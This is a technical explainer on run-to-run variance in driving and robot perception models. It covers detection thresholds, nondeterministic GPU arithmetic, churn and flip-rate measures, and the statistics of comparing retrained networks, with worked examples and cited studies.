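# Run-to-run variance and decision stability in the perception models of robots and vehicles

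## Why the same perception model can give different results

A perception model turns data from cameras, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) or radar into objects, labels, positions or free space, so that a vehicle or robot can plan its movements. Engineers make one by training a neural network on labelled recordings. A program adjusts millions of numbers, called weights, until the network's outputs match the labels well. If they train again from the same data and code, they usually get a somewhat different network, and the two networks give different results for some objects. A single trained network can also give different results when somebody repeats the same test on it.

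Run-to-run variance is the spread of results across repeats of training or testing with the same intended settings. It covers both retraining variance, which comes from training the model again, and execution variance, which comes from running one fixed model again on hardware, in simulation or on a test track. Decision stability, which is measured on single cases instead of overall scores, is how often the decision on the same object or scene stays the same across repeated runs.

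### From a sensor reading to a brake command

Many perception models are object detectors. *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) describes a detector's output as a list of boxes, each with a label (car, pedestrian and so on) and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Detectors for driving usually add heading, speed and distance. Many boxes in the raw list correspond to nothing real, so the software discards any box that scores below a threshold. The default threshold is 0.4 in Autoware's *lidar centerpoint*, a detector in an open-source driving system, so the rest of the vehicle's software receives a pedestrian's box if it scores 0.41 but not if it scores 0.39.

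The choice of threshold involves a trade-off between missed obstacles and false alarms. *Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026) reports results for a camera check that confirms obstacles before a vehicle brakes. At the deployed threshold of 0.025, the check confirmed 99.4% of real obstacles (recall), but only 66.4% of its confirmations were real obstacles (precision). The best balance between the two was somewhere between 0.050 and 0.080, and recall collapsed above 0.100. For an emergency brake, the low threshold was the better choice despite its false alarms.

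After a detection clears the threshold, tracking software links it to detections from other moments, a predictor estimates where each object is heading, and a rule decides whether to brake or continue. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Pan, Nenchev and colleagues, 2026) describes such a rule for a backup braking system with its own lidar. This system groups laser points by distance and needs no neural network, but its later steps are typical. It watches only the corridor that the vehicle's body is about to sweep. An object in the emergency zone normally triggers the brakes only after it has shown up in enough scans. The system skips this wait when something very near obstructs a large enough part of the corridor. A separate test checks whether the object will still be in the way when the vehicle arrives and whether braking has become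 urgent, and this condition must also hold over consecutive scans. Requiring several scans prevents one noisy measurement from stopping the vehicle, but it also means that a detection that drops out at the wrong moment can delay braking.

The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, has documented how an unstable label can affect a vehicle's braking. In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It then switched her label between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", at one stage several times in little more than a second. Each change discarded her tracking history, so the software had no past movement to extrapolate from and repeatedly predicted that she would stay where she was. It did not place her fully in the vehicle's path until 1.2 seconds before impact,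 too late to avoid her within its braking limits. It then held back the brakes for another second because Uber had built in a delay over concerns about false alarms. This happened within one drive, so it is not a measurement of run-to-run variance, but a label that differed between two runs would pass through the same tracking, prediction and braking software.

### How benchmarks score a detector

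Researchers who publish comparisons of detectors usually compare each detector's boxes with boxes that people have drawn, and condense the result into one or two numbers. They usually don't examine how the detector's output affects braking.

The standard measure is mean average precision (mAP). Lowering the confidence threshold generally raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision summarises this trade-off across all thresholds for one class of object, and mAP is the mean over classes. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), a widely used collection of driving recordings from Boston and Singapore, counts a box as correct if its centre is close enough to the true centre on the ground. Its mAP is averaged over four distance limits (0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres) as well as over classes.

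A detector can find a car and still get its speed badly wrong. Caesar and colleagues therefore proposed the nuScenes detection score, NDS, which combines mAP with five average errors: position, size, heading, speed and attributes (whether a person is sitting or standing, for example). With mAP on a scale from 0 to 1,

$$\text{NDS} = \frac{1}{10}\left[5\,\text{mAP} + \sum_{\text{five errors}} \bigl(1 - \min(1, \text{error})\bigr)\right]$$

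Half the score depends on finding objects and half on measuring them well. *EviScope* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a camera and radar detector for trucks with an mAP of 0.259 and errors of 0.655, 0.418, 0.537, 0.747 and 0.123. Five times the mAP is 1.295, and subtracting each error from 1 and adding the results gives 2.520. A tenth of the total is about 0.381, which papers usually print as 38.1.

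Neither number measures what a vehicle does at the one threshold it uses. Two networks with the same mAP can differ in which pedestrians they score above 0.4. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews work by Oksuz and colleagues, who argue that developers must therefore judge a deployed detector at its operating threshold.

### What changes when training repeats

Training starts from random initial weights. The program then works through the examples in small batches, in shuffled order, and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch. In a step called augmentation, it also alters the examples at random, for instance by flipping or cropping images, so that the network does not learn accidental details. A pseudo-random generator determines all these choices, and the training seed is the number that fixes its sequence. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) used separate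 seeds for initial weights, data order and augmentation. With all three fixed, repeated training produced the same network every time.

Fixing the seed does not always make results repeatable. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) also lists random operations inside the network during training and low-level arithmetic libraries as sources of variation. No seed controls the libraries. In the one Summers and Dinneen tested, developers could only switch the irregular behaviour off, which reduced speed by about 15%. Lyu and colleagues set initial weights and data order with their seed, but some operations in their detector are not deterministic, so two of their runs with the same seed would still differ. For PyTorch, a common software framework for training, *Reproducibility* (2026) warns that identical seeds do not guarantee identical results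 across software releases or platforms.

How much variation remains after fixing the seeds depends on the machine and on the operations a network uses. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) measured churn, the share of test cases on which two models give different predictions. With all randomness removed from training, churn fell to zero on an ordinary processor, but some remained on the specialised chips that most people train on.

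### Why the order of additions changes the result

What is left over comes from rounding. A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds after every addition. In 16-bit floating-point format, the default precision for the Autoware detector above, the only whole numbers available between 2,048 and 4,096 are the even ones. Now add 2,048, 1 and 1:

- (2,048 + 1) + 1 = 2,048
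- 2,048 + (1 + 1) = 2,050

On the first line, this format can't represent the exact result, 2,049, so the computer rounds it to 2,048. The same happens when the second 1 is added. On the second line, the two 1s are added first, and their sum is large enough to change the result. The 32-bit format has much finer steps, but the order of addition can still change the result.

A graphics processor (GPU) splits long sums into pieces, computes them in parallel, and then combines them. Many GPU routines combine the pieces in a fixed order and give exactly the same result each time. Others use atomic additions, which add each piece to the total as soon as it is ready, so the order can change from run to run. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) traced all the genuine run-to-run variation in its experiments to atomic additions, and found them only in a few specific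 routines.

Rounding differences affect training more than they affect running a finished network. PyTorch offers four implementations of attention, an operation in many recent networks. All four are deterministic in the forward pass, which computes the output, but by default three are not deterministic in the backward pass, which computes how to change the weights. A rounding difference in the backward pass alters the weights, which alters the next step, and so on for the rest of training. Summers and Dinneen changed one weight by the smallest amount the number format allows and ended up with a noticeably different network.

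In a trained network, the difference cannot grow over thousands of steps as it can during training. Summers and Dinneen measured a discrepancy of 0.003% in a single operation, which would move a score across 0.4 only if the score was already extremely close to it. It is not always safe to assume the effect is this small, because *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues, 2024) points to cases of extreme sensitivity both in running networks and in training them.

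### What changes when a fixed model runs again

Before a trained network goes into a vehicle, developers usually compile it for the target hardware. NVIDIA's TensorRT does this by timing several implementations of each layer and keeping the fastest. Other work on the chip affects the timings, so a second build may keep different implementations, which add numbers in a different order. NVIDIA's *Precision Control* warns that repeated builds typically do not give bit-identical results, though according to NVIDIA's *How TensorRT Works* the effect on the final output is usually very small. Developers can save the choices from one build and reuse them in the next. With Autoware's *lidar transfusion*, another lidar detector, each computer compiles the network at first launch, so two vehicles with the same model file could run slightly different arithmetic. Using different chips adds to this variation.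 *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains that a single device typically gives repeatable results, but two generations of GPU are not guaranteed to use the same routine.

Once the build is done, the same input in the same environment gives the same output. NVIDIA lists a few exceptions, such as layers that draw random numbers and inputs whose position or neighbours in a batch change. Steps outside the network can also make results vary. Lidar detectors often begin by sorting laser points into small cells, with a cap on how many they keep. The software library OneDL-MMCV uses a deterministic version of this step by default, but also offers a faster one that is not deterministic.

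Timing is harder to control. The cameras on the nuScenes cars record 12 frames a second and the lidar records 20 scans, so some scans have no matching camera frame. If a system starts a few milliseconds later, or its processor is busier, it may combine different frames. Uber's software gave priority to more recent detections when it classified an object, so the classification could depend on which sensor had reported last.

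Sensors also introduce variation. Caesar and colleagues give the accuracy of their lidar as plus or minus 2 centimetres and that of their radar as 0.1 km/h, and their cameras adjust exposure automatically. Even a parked car facing an empty street would record slightly different numbers in every frame. Averages over a whole test set may barely change in response. *NCGR* (2026), a study of misaligned cameras, scored one trained detector under four random draws of simulated, changing misalignment, and NDS stayed between 39.7 and 39.9. Many individual objects could have crossed the threshold in both directions while the average stayed steady, so the result does not show how stable the individual decisions were.

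A simulator replaces the sensor noise with its own. Pan and colleagues use this deliberately by running many simulated encounters with randomly drawn conditions. Some simulators also vary unintentionally, for instance because the timing of their updates depends on how busy the computer is. The effect can build up in a closed-loop test, in which the model's outputs steer the vehicle or robot and so change what it sees next. For example, a car that brakes a tenth of a second later reaches the next junction later and meets different traffic there.

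### Three ways in which variance bears on safety

A deployed system may brake for a pedestrian on one approach but not on a second approach at the same speed. This is execution variance, and the weights don't cause it, since they are the same both times. A frozen network with fixed arithmetic always returns the same boxes for the same image, so any change in its behaviour must come from something else, such as the sensor data, the timing, the build or a non-deterministic step. This repeatability is only partly reassuring, because a network that misses a pedestrian in a given image will miss her every time it processes that image, and because a camera on the road never records precisely the same image twice.

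An update may lose detections that the old model made. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) write in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* that perception models need further training throughout their working lives. The nuScenes validation set contains roughly 122,000 objects, according to *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026). If the old and new networks each detect 90,000 of them, the new network may still have lost several thousand of the old one's detections and gained as many others. Some of these differences would occur even if the engineers had changed only the random seed. Evidence that the old network detected a particular kind of cyclist therefore does not automatically apply to the new one.

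A safety claim may also rest on one lucky run. Lyu and colleagues trained their baseline detector seven times, and the highest and lowest scores differed by 1.51 NDS. The two best published results on the same benchmark differ by 1.0, and every published result there comes from a single run, so the ranking could depend partly on the random seed. A developer who trains several networks and reports the best score as typical can also overstate how well the method usually performs. Similarly, a vehicle can pass a single test drive by luck.

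Retraining variance affects vehicles on the road when a developer ships a retrained network that has lost detections, or when someone approves a network on the strength of one favourable result. It does not make a car behave differently from one day to the next, because the network's weights stay frozen after release. Since the variance is a difference between trained networks, ten laps of a test track with a single network do not measure it. Training ten networks can, but that does not show whether the one in the vehicle will brake on every lap.

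## How variation between runs is measured

Suppose engineers train the same pedestrian detector ten times, changing only the training seed, and test each network on the same 1,000 pedestrians. Every network misses 10 of them. In case A, all ten networks miss the same 10 people. In case B, each network misses a different 10. Every network has a 1% miss rate in both cases, so the miss rate has no spread across runs. But replacing one network with another doesn't change which pedestrians are detected in case A, while in case B the new network misses 10 people the old one detected and detects the 10 it missed. Distinguishing the two cases requires a measure that compares the networks' results for each pedestrian.

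### Spread and worst runs

The usual summary of repeated runs is the standard deviation. For $n$ runs with scores $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and mean $\bar{x}$, it is

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - \bar{x})^2}$$

The standard deviation is calculated with a divisor of $n-1$ because the runs are a sample of the networks that the training procedure could produce, and dividing by $n$ would understate their spread. The choice matters when there are few runs. *A shape-similarity latent space for fluid interfaces* (2026) trained every model with three seeds and notes that, for three runs, dividing by $n-1$ gives a standard deviation 1.22 times larger than dividing by $n$.

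The range, the highest score minus the lowest, is easier to understand than the standard deviation but harder to compare between experiments with different numbers of runs, because an extra run can widen it but never narrow it. The seven baseline runs of Lyu and colleagues had a range of 1.51 NDS and a standard deviation of 0.67.

Neither the standard deviation nor the interquartile range (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles) describes a single bad network well. In case C, nine networks miss 5 pedestrians each and the tenth misses 55. The average miss rate is still 1%. The standard deviation is 1.6 percentage points, but several mediocre networks could produce the same value. The interquartile range is zero.

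Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, recommend reporting the interquartile range together with a measure of the tail. They borrow the tail measure from finance, where it goes by the name of conditional value at risk:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \mathbb{E}\left[X \mid X \le \text{VaR}_\alpha(X)\right]$$

Here $X$ is a score for which higher is better, and $\text{VaR}_\alpha$ is the value below which a share $\alpha$ of the runs fall. The measure is the mean of the worst runs. In case C, the worst tenth of the networks averages a miss rate of 5.5%, and the worst fifth averages 3%. Chan and colleagues compute the measure separately for repeated training and for repeated trials of one trained system, which separates retraining variance from execution variance. In their experiments, the algorithms with the best median performance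 were not always the most reliable.

Tail measures need many runs. With ten runs, the worst tenth is a single network, and there is only a 40% chance of including any network from the worst 5% that the procedure would produce ($1 - 0.95^{10}$).

### Separating the training seed from the test data

A measured miss rate depends partly on the network and partly on which pedestrians happen to be in the test. The law of total variance separates the two. Let $\theta$ be the miss rate that a given network would have over an unlimited supply of pedestrians, and $R$ the rate measured on a finite sample. If each network gets its own random sample,

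$$\text{Var}(R) = \underbrace{\text{Var}(\theta)}_{\text{training seed}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\text{Var}(R \mid \text{network})\right]}_{\text{test sample}}$$

To prove this, let $\mu$ be the average of $\theta$ over all networks, so that $R - \mu = (\theta - \mu) + (R - \theta)$. Squaring and averaging gives the two terms above plus a cross term. For each network, $R - \theta$ averages to zero over test samples, so the cross term is zero.

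Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, conclude that a larger test set shrinks only the second term, the sampling noise. Suppose the true miss rates of retrained networks vary around 1% with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. A test on 1,000 pedestrians adds sampling noise of 0.31 points, for a total standard deviation of 0.37. A test on 100,000 pedestrians cuts the noise to 0.03 points, but the total only falls to 0.20. Beyond that, more labelled test data barely helps, and only more training runs make the estimate of the average miss rate more precise.

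Engineers usually test all networks on the same pedestrians, so the difficulty of that test set shifts all the scores together. The sampling formula can therefore be far off in predicting the spread between networks. For a 1% miss rate on 1,000 pedestrians, it predicts a scatter of about 3 misses around 10. Networks with unrelated misses would scatter by about that much, and their totals are identical in case B only to keep the example simple. In case A, the scatter is zero because the networks miss the same pedestrians.

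Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, takes the split further. He trained agents to find a ball in small grid mazes, with 30 seeds for each of two network designs, and then replayed every trained network three more times. Writing "scene" for his mazes, the variance between the scores of different seeds is

$$V = \sigma^2_{\text{seed}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}\times\text{scene}}}{n_{\text{scenes}}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{n_{\text{scenes}}\, n_{\text{repeats}}}$$

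The first term covers seeds that perform better or worse on every scene. The middle term covers seeds that perform poorly on different scenes, as in case B. The formula divides this term by the number of scenes, so a large test set steadies the average but not any single decision. The last term is execution variance, the change in output when the same network processes the same scene again.

Whether execution noise is the largest source of variance depends on the score. For the final success rate in Reveron-Fonseca's mazes, it made up 16% of the variance between seeds for one design and 37% for the other. For a yes/no verdict on whether each agent had learned the task, it made up 76%. Replaying the same saved networks changed the verdict for 8 of 30. A small difference near the pass mark can reverse the verdict, so a pass/fail result from one test is a poor measure of a network.

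The training data is a sample, and driving on other days would have produced different recordings. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) compared this source of variance with the others on five tasks, including image classification and segmentation. They repeated training 200 times for each source while holding the rest fixed. Redrawing the training and test examples from the available data caused the most variance, much of it explained by the limited size of the test sets. Changing the initial weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as changing the data order. The total was about as large as the typical improvement between successive published methods. A standard deviation across seeds on fixed data therefore omits a large part of the uncertainty about a training method.

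### Churn and the flip rate of single objects

None of these measures separates case A from case B if the engineers look only at totals. Churn does. For two models $f$ and $g$ and $N$ test cases,

$$\text{churn}(f, g) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i) \ne g(x_i)\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the two predictions differ and 0 if they agree. For the pedestrian detector, the prediction is whether the network detects a labelled person at its operating threshold. This version ignores false alarms, which have no labelled object to attach to. Counting those requires matching the boxes of one network with the boxes of the other.

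Churn cannot exceed the sum of the two error rates, as *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* proves. If two models give different predictions for a case, at most one of them is right, so at least one is wrong. Every disagreement therefore lies among the errors of $f$ or the errors of $g$, and

$$\text{churn}(f, g) \le e_f + e_g$$

Churn also has a lower limit when each case has only two possible answers, or when all wrong answers count as one outcome. Models that agree on a case are then both right or both wrong, so churn is at least the difference between their error rates. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of two models with accuracies of 90% and 91%. Their churn can range from 1%, if the second model gets every case right that the first does, to 19%, if the two models are never wrong on the same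 case.

Case A has a churn of 0, the lower limit, and case B has a churn of 1% + 1% = 2%, the upper limit. Real networks fall somewhere in between, and their churn can't be determined from accuracy alone. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* reports that repeated runs on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, had 76% accuracy with a standard deviation of only 0.11 points. Two such networks disagreed on 15.2% of the images, compared with an upper limit of 48%.

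The same idea works for one object at a time. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, define the flip rate of a test case as the probability that two independently trained models disagree on it. They estimate it from ten trained networks, which form 45 pairs. If $k$ of $n$ networks miss a pedestrian, the flip rate is the number of disagreeing pairs divided by the number of all pairs:

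$$\hat{\rho} = \frac{k(n-k)}{n(n-1)/2}$$

In case B, 100 pedestrians are each missed by one network, so each has a flip rate of 9/45, or 20%. The other 900 have a flip rate of zero. The average over all 1,000 is 2%, which is the churn. This average does not show how the instability is distributed, since 36 pedestrians each missed by half of the networks would also give a churn of 2%.

Prastalo and Jablonka compared pairs of networks on nine chemistry datasets, changing both the seed and the sample of training data between runs. Two networks differed in accuracy by 1.3 to 4.2 points on average and disagreed on 8.0% to 21.8% of the molecules.

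For more than two models, Watson-Daniels and colleagues use a stricter measure called ambiguity, the share of cases on which at least two models in a set of similarly good ones disagree. Adding models to the set can raise ambiguity but never lower it, so the figure means little unless the number of models is also reported.

| Measure | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate of every network | 1% | 1% |
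| Standard deviation across networks | 0 | 0 |
| Mean miss rate of the worst two networks | 1% | 1% |
| Churn between any two networks | 0 | 2% |
| Ambiguity across all ten networks | 0 | 10% |
| Pedestrians that all ten networks miss | 10 | 0 |
| Misses after a majority vote | 10 | 0 |

Case B shows that a stable average can hide unstable decisions, including detections lost in an update. In Case A, every decision is stable, but ten are wrong every time. Retraining the model, repeating runs and comparing the results would not reveal these errors, which appear only when the decisions are checked against the labels.

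The cases also call for different remedies. If all ten networks run together and the majority decides, nine networks outvote the one that misses a pedestrian in case B, and all 100 affected people are detected. In case A all ten networks make the same mistakes, so voting cannot correct them, and engineers would need different training data, a different design or another sensor. Methods that lower churn therefore call for caution. If a change to training made every network in case B miss the same ten people, churn would fall from 2% to zero, but each network would still miss ten people and voting would no longer help. A report of low churn therefore also needs to give the number of objects that every run misses.

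### What three to ten runs can show

Three to ten training runs give only an estimate of a method's average score. The standard error measures how far such an estimate typically lies from the true average. For $n$ independent runs it is $s/\sqrt{n}$, so four times as many runs halve it. A 95% confidence interval extends some multiple of the standard error on either side:

$$\bar{x} \pm t_{n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

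The multiplier $t_{n-1}$ approaches 1.96 for large samples but is much larger for small ones, because a few runs also give a poor estimate of $s$. *Theory-Guided Instance-Dependent Early Stopping via Second-Order Loss Dynamics* (2026) compares methods on three seeds, which requires a multiplier of 4.303. The last column below assumes that the number of missed pedestrians has a standard deviation of 3 across seeds.

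| Runs | Multiplier | Half-width of interval | Half-width in misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 2.48 $s$ | 7.5 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.24 $s$ | 3.7 |
| 7 | 2.45 | 0.92 $s$ | 2.8 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.72 $s$ | 2.1 |

With three runs and an average of 10 misses, the interval is 2.5 to 17.5. These figures assume that scores follow a bell curve, which three runs are too few to confirm. In cases A and B, the formula gives an interval of zero width. This is correct for the average on those 1,000 pedestrians, but it doesn't measure how stable the individual decisions are.

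The standard deviation is even harder to estimate than the average. Under the same bell-curve assumption, the true value could be between half and six times the measured value after three runs, and between about 0.7 and 1.8 times after ten. A result reported as "±0.2 over three seeds" is therefore weak evidence of how unstable the method is.

A common mistake is to count test cases as runs. Ten networks tested on 1,000 pedestrians make 10,000 decisions but represent only ten training runs. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) likewise notes that its 200 test questions are not 200 training seeds. Knopov and Shvai used simulations to test uncertainty estimates based on the test items alone. Where seeds mattered most, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true difference between two methods only about 53% of the time, and adding runs did not help.

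Runs can also be less independent than they look. Developers often tune settings such as the learning rate once and reuse them for every seed. If this gives the scores an average correlation $\rho$, Bouthillier and colleagues show that the variance of the mean of $k$ runs is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho\,\sigma^2$$

The part of the variance that comes from correlation between runs does not shrink as the number of runs, $k$, grows. With a correlation of 0.3, averaging ten runs gives a less precise estimate than averaging three independent ones. In the experiments, changing only the initial weights never gave a more precise estimate than about two fully independent repeats, even after 100 runs. Also changing the data split, data order and augmentation gave a much more precise estimate with no extra computing. Producing 100 results this way took 21 hours of computing, compared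 with 1,070 hours for tuning the settings afresh each time.

### Comparing two methods

Most repeated runs serve a comparison, for example between the current training method and a proposed replacement. In a paired-seed comparison, researchers train both methods on the same set of seeds and analyse the difference seed by seed. The variance of that difference is

$$\sigma^2_{A-B} = \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B$$

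where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two methods' scores across seeds. If each method's misses vary with a standard deviation of 3, the difference between unrelated runs varies by 4.2. With a correlation of 0.8 it varies by only 1.9. Lyu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.79 between their two detectors, which cut the figure from about 1.54 to 0.96 NDS.

Pairing runs by seed works to the extent that the seed fixes the same sources of randomness for both methods. Two networks of different shapes cannot share initial weights, but they can share data order and augmentation. Bouthillier and colleagues advise pairing even in doubtful cases, since it might not help much but would not hurt.

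They also propose a way to express the result that needs no judgement about how many points of accuracy matter. It is the probability that method A beats method B in one run, estimated from $k$ pairs in which higher scores are better:

$$P(A > B) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}\left[x_i^A > x_i^B\right]$$

A value of 0.5 means that the methods are equally likely to win. Bouthillier and colleagues accept method A as better if the 95% confidence interval lies above 0.5 and its upper end exceeds 0.75. They find the interval by resampling the pairs. If a new detector misses fewer pedestrians on 8 of 10 seeds, the estimate is 0.8, but the interval starts at 0.5, so the result does not count. Nine wins out of ten would pass. The 0.75 condition is lenient, since it only requires that a worthwhile improvement remain possible.

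In simulations based on five tasks, comparing single runs missed about 75% of real improvements and gave a false alarm about 10% of the time. Averaging 50 runs but requiring a gain as large as a typical published improvement missed about 90% of real improvements. The proposed rule missed about 30% and gave a false alarm about 5% of the time.

$P(A > B)$ ignores how much one detector beats the other by, which is a drawback for safety decisions. A detector that misses one fewer pedestrian than the other on nine seeds but 50 more on the tenth still scores 0.9. The mean of the worst runs would show the failure on the tenth seed.

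### How many runs a difference requires

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a difference that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. For a true difference $\Delta$, the approximate number of runs is

$$n_{\text{unpaired, per method}} = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} \approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}, \qquad n_{\text{pairs}} \approx 7.8\,\frac{\sigma_{A-B}^2}{\Delta^2}$$

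Suppose again that the number of missed pedestrians varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3, and that a new method lowers the average from 10 to 8. Detecting this difference takes 36 runs of each method without pairing, or 8 pairs of runs if the seeds are paired and the correlation is 0.8. If the new method lowers the average by only one, it takes 142 runs of each method or 29 pairs, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of runs needed.

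Calculations for real systems give similar numbers. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training with reinforcement learning, measured a standard deviation of about 5 points between seeds. It calculates that detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 runs per method, a gain of 3 points takes 44 and a gain of 2 points takes 99. Reveron-Fonseca needed 3 paired seeds for a gap of 20 points in success rate, 11 for 10 points and 43 for 5 points. His yes/no verdict would have needed 93 seeds for a 10-point gap. Bouthillier and colleagues calculate that detecting a $P(A > B)$ of 0.75 with 95% power takes 29 runs. For unpaired bell-shaped scores, that probability corresponds to a difference of about one standard deviation. A probability of 0.55 would take more than 700 runs.

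The same formula applies to execution variance, with repeated trials in place of training runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) measured a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points between repeated evaluations of AI agents. With that standard deviation, the formula gives 36 repeats per system to detect a one-point difference and 9 to detect a two-point difference.

Comparisons with few seeds can miss large effects. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) describes a comparison that found no significant difference with five seeds and a clear one with fifteen. In its simulations, when one method's worst-case result was 1.5 times the other's, the test had a 33% chance of detecting the difference with five seeds, 69% with ten and 84% with fifteen. With only three seeds, some tests cannot find a significant difference at all. Even if all three seeds favour the same method, a sign test,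 which counts only wins and losses, gives a p-value of 0.25, the probability that three coin tosses all match. That test needs six unanimous seeds to give a p-value below 0.05.

All of these formulas need a value for the standard deviation before the experiment starts. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests a pilot of about ten seeds. A smaller pilot can be badly misleading. Knopov and Shvai started from a published comparison with two runs per method and calculated that a conclusive version needed 12. But two runs left the standard deviation so uncertain that the true requirement could have been anything from 4 to 3,542. They advise planning with a cautiously high estimate of the variance and with at least five runs.

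That comparison was meant to show that two methods perform equally well, which is also what a developer wants to show after an update. Knopov and Shvai fix the largest difference that would not matter and require the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie within that limit. Failing to find a difference is not enough, because a weak test misses most differences. With two runs per method, the original study had about a 3% chance of passing Knopov and Shvai's test, even if the methods were identical.

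### Why rare hazards need measures for single objects

An average over many pedestrians changes little when a failure affects only a few of them. Suppose two of the 1,000 pedestrians use wheelchairs, and every network trained with the old method detects both, while every network trained with a new method misses both. The average number of misses per network rises by only 2, and detecting that increase takes 36 unpaired runs per method. In a table with one row per pedestrian, ten networks per method are plenty, because those two rows change from 0 misses out of 10 to 10 out of 10.

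Smaller changes are harder to interpret. If five of the ten new networks miss someone whom all ten old ones detected, the p-value for that person is about 0.03. When engineers check 1,000 people, such results can occur by chance. They avoid this problem by listing the hazards that matter before they look at the results.

Comparing two particular networks, such as the one in the vehicle and its replacement, requires a different method. McNemar's test uses only the objects that one network detects and the other misses, since the objects on which they agree don't show which is better. If the replacement misses 12 pedestrians that the current network detects, and detects 4 that the current one misses, total misses rise from 10 to 18, but the p-value is 0.08. The test addresses whether the replacement is worse in general. For a safety review, the list of 12 newly missed pedestrians may be more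 useful than the p-value, since the reviewers can check whether those pedestrians have something in common.

Detecting an object in every run is weak evidence of reliability when there are so few runs. If all ten networks detect a certain pedestrian, the exact 95% confidence interval for the chance that a newly trained network would miss that person still reaches up to 31%. Bringing this limit below 1% would take 368 networks without a miss. The same figures apply to repeated independent trials of one fixed network in the same encounter, and 368 trials are at least conceivable in simulation. For retraining, engineers can pool similar objects, for instance by testing each of ten networks on 40 wheelchair users. The resulting 400 decisions are not independent, because a network that fails to recognise one wheelchair may well fail on the others too.

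## Experiments that retrain image classifiers

An image classifier gives each picture a single label. It is simpler than a detector, which also has to find the objects, and takes much less computation to train. Researchers have therefore retrained small classifiers hundreds or even tens of thousands of times, changing one thing at a time, which would be impractical with a full driving detector. Many of these experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as dogs and trucks, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing.

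A 2021 study by Picard drew attention to how much the seed can matter. *Calibrated Chaos* (Jordan, 2023) reports that Picard found seeds whose CIFAR-10 accuracies differed by 1.3 percentage points. For most of the benchmark's history, the two best published methods were less than 1 point apart. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) reports that Picard also trained on ImageNet with 50 seeds and measured a standard deviation of 0.1 points and a gap of 0.5 points between the best and worst. Picard found this worrying because researchers widely treat half a point on ImageNet as a significant improvement. A gap of about this size is expected from 50 seeds, since 50 draws from a normal distribution typically span 4.5 standard deviations. But a researcher who tried 50 seeds and published only the best result would gain about 0.2 points without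 improving the method.

Researchers have since tried to find out where these differences come from, and whether a network from a lucky seed is really any better.

### Changing one source of randomness at a time

Summers and Dinneen trained a 14-layer network 100 times on CIFAR-10 for each source of randomness, with the other sources fixed. They measured the spread in accuracy and the average churn between pairs of networks.

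| What differed between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Churn |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Data order | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Augmentation | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Low-level arithmetic only | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All of these | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One initial weight, by the smallest possible step | 0.21 | 10.6% |

If the sources contributed independently, their variances would add up, and all four together would give a standard deviation of about 0.47. The measured value was 0.26, hardly more than for any single source. Summers and Dinneen conclude that the source barely matters, because any change to the weights, however small, sets off the same instability in training.

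They followed one pair of networks that initially differed only in the last binary digit of a single weight. Their accuracies differed by 0.18 points after one epoch (one pass through the training data), 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three. The gap then closed, and both networks finished at about 90%. But in the repeated version of this experiment, the finished networks disagreed on 10.6% of the images (last row of the table).

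The instability depends on the network having at least one hidden layer (a layer between input and output). Training a linear classifier is a problem with a single best solution, and when Summers and Dinneen changed one digit in that setting, no test predictions changed. Adding one hidden layer brought the spread back. The effect was weaker on MNIST, an easy collection of handwritten numerals on which their network reached 99.14% accuracy. The one-digit change caused a churn of 0.30% on MNIST, compared with 0.56% for all sources together.

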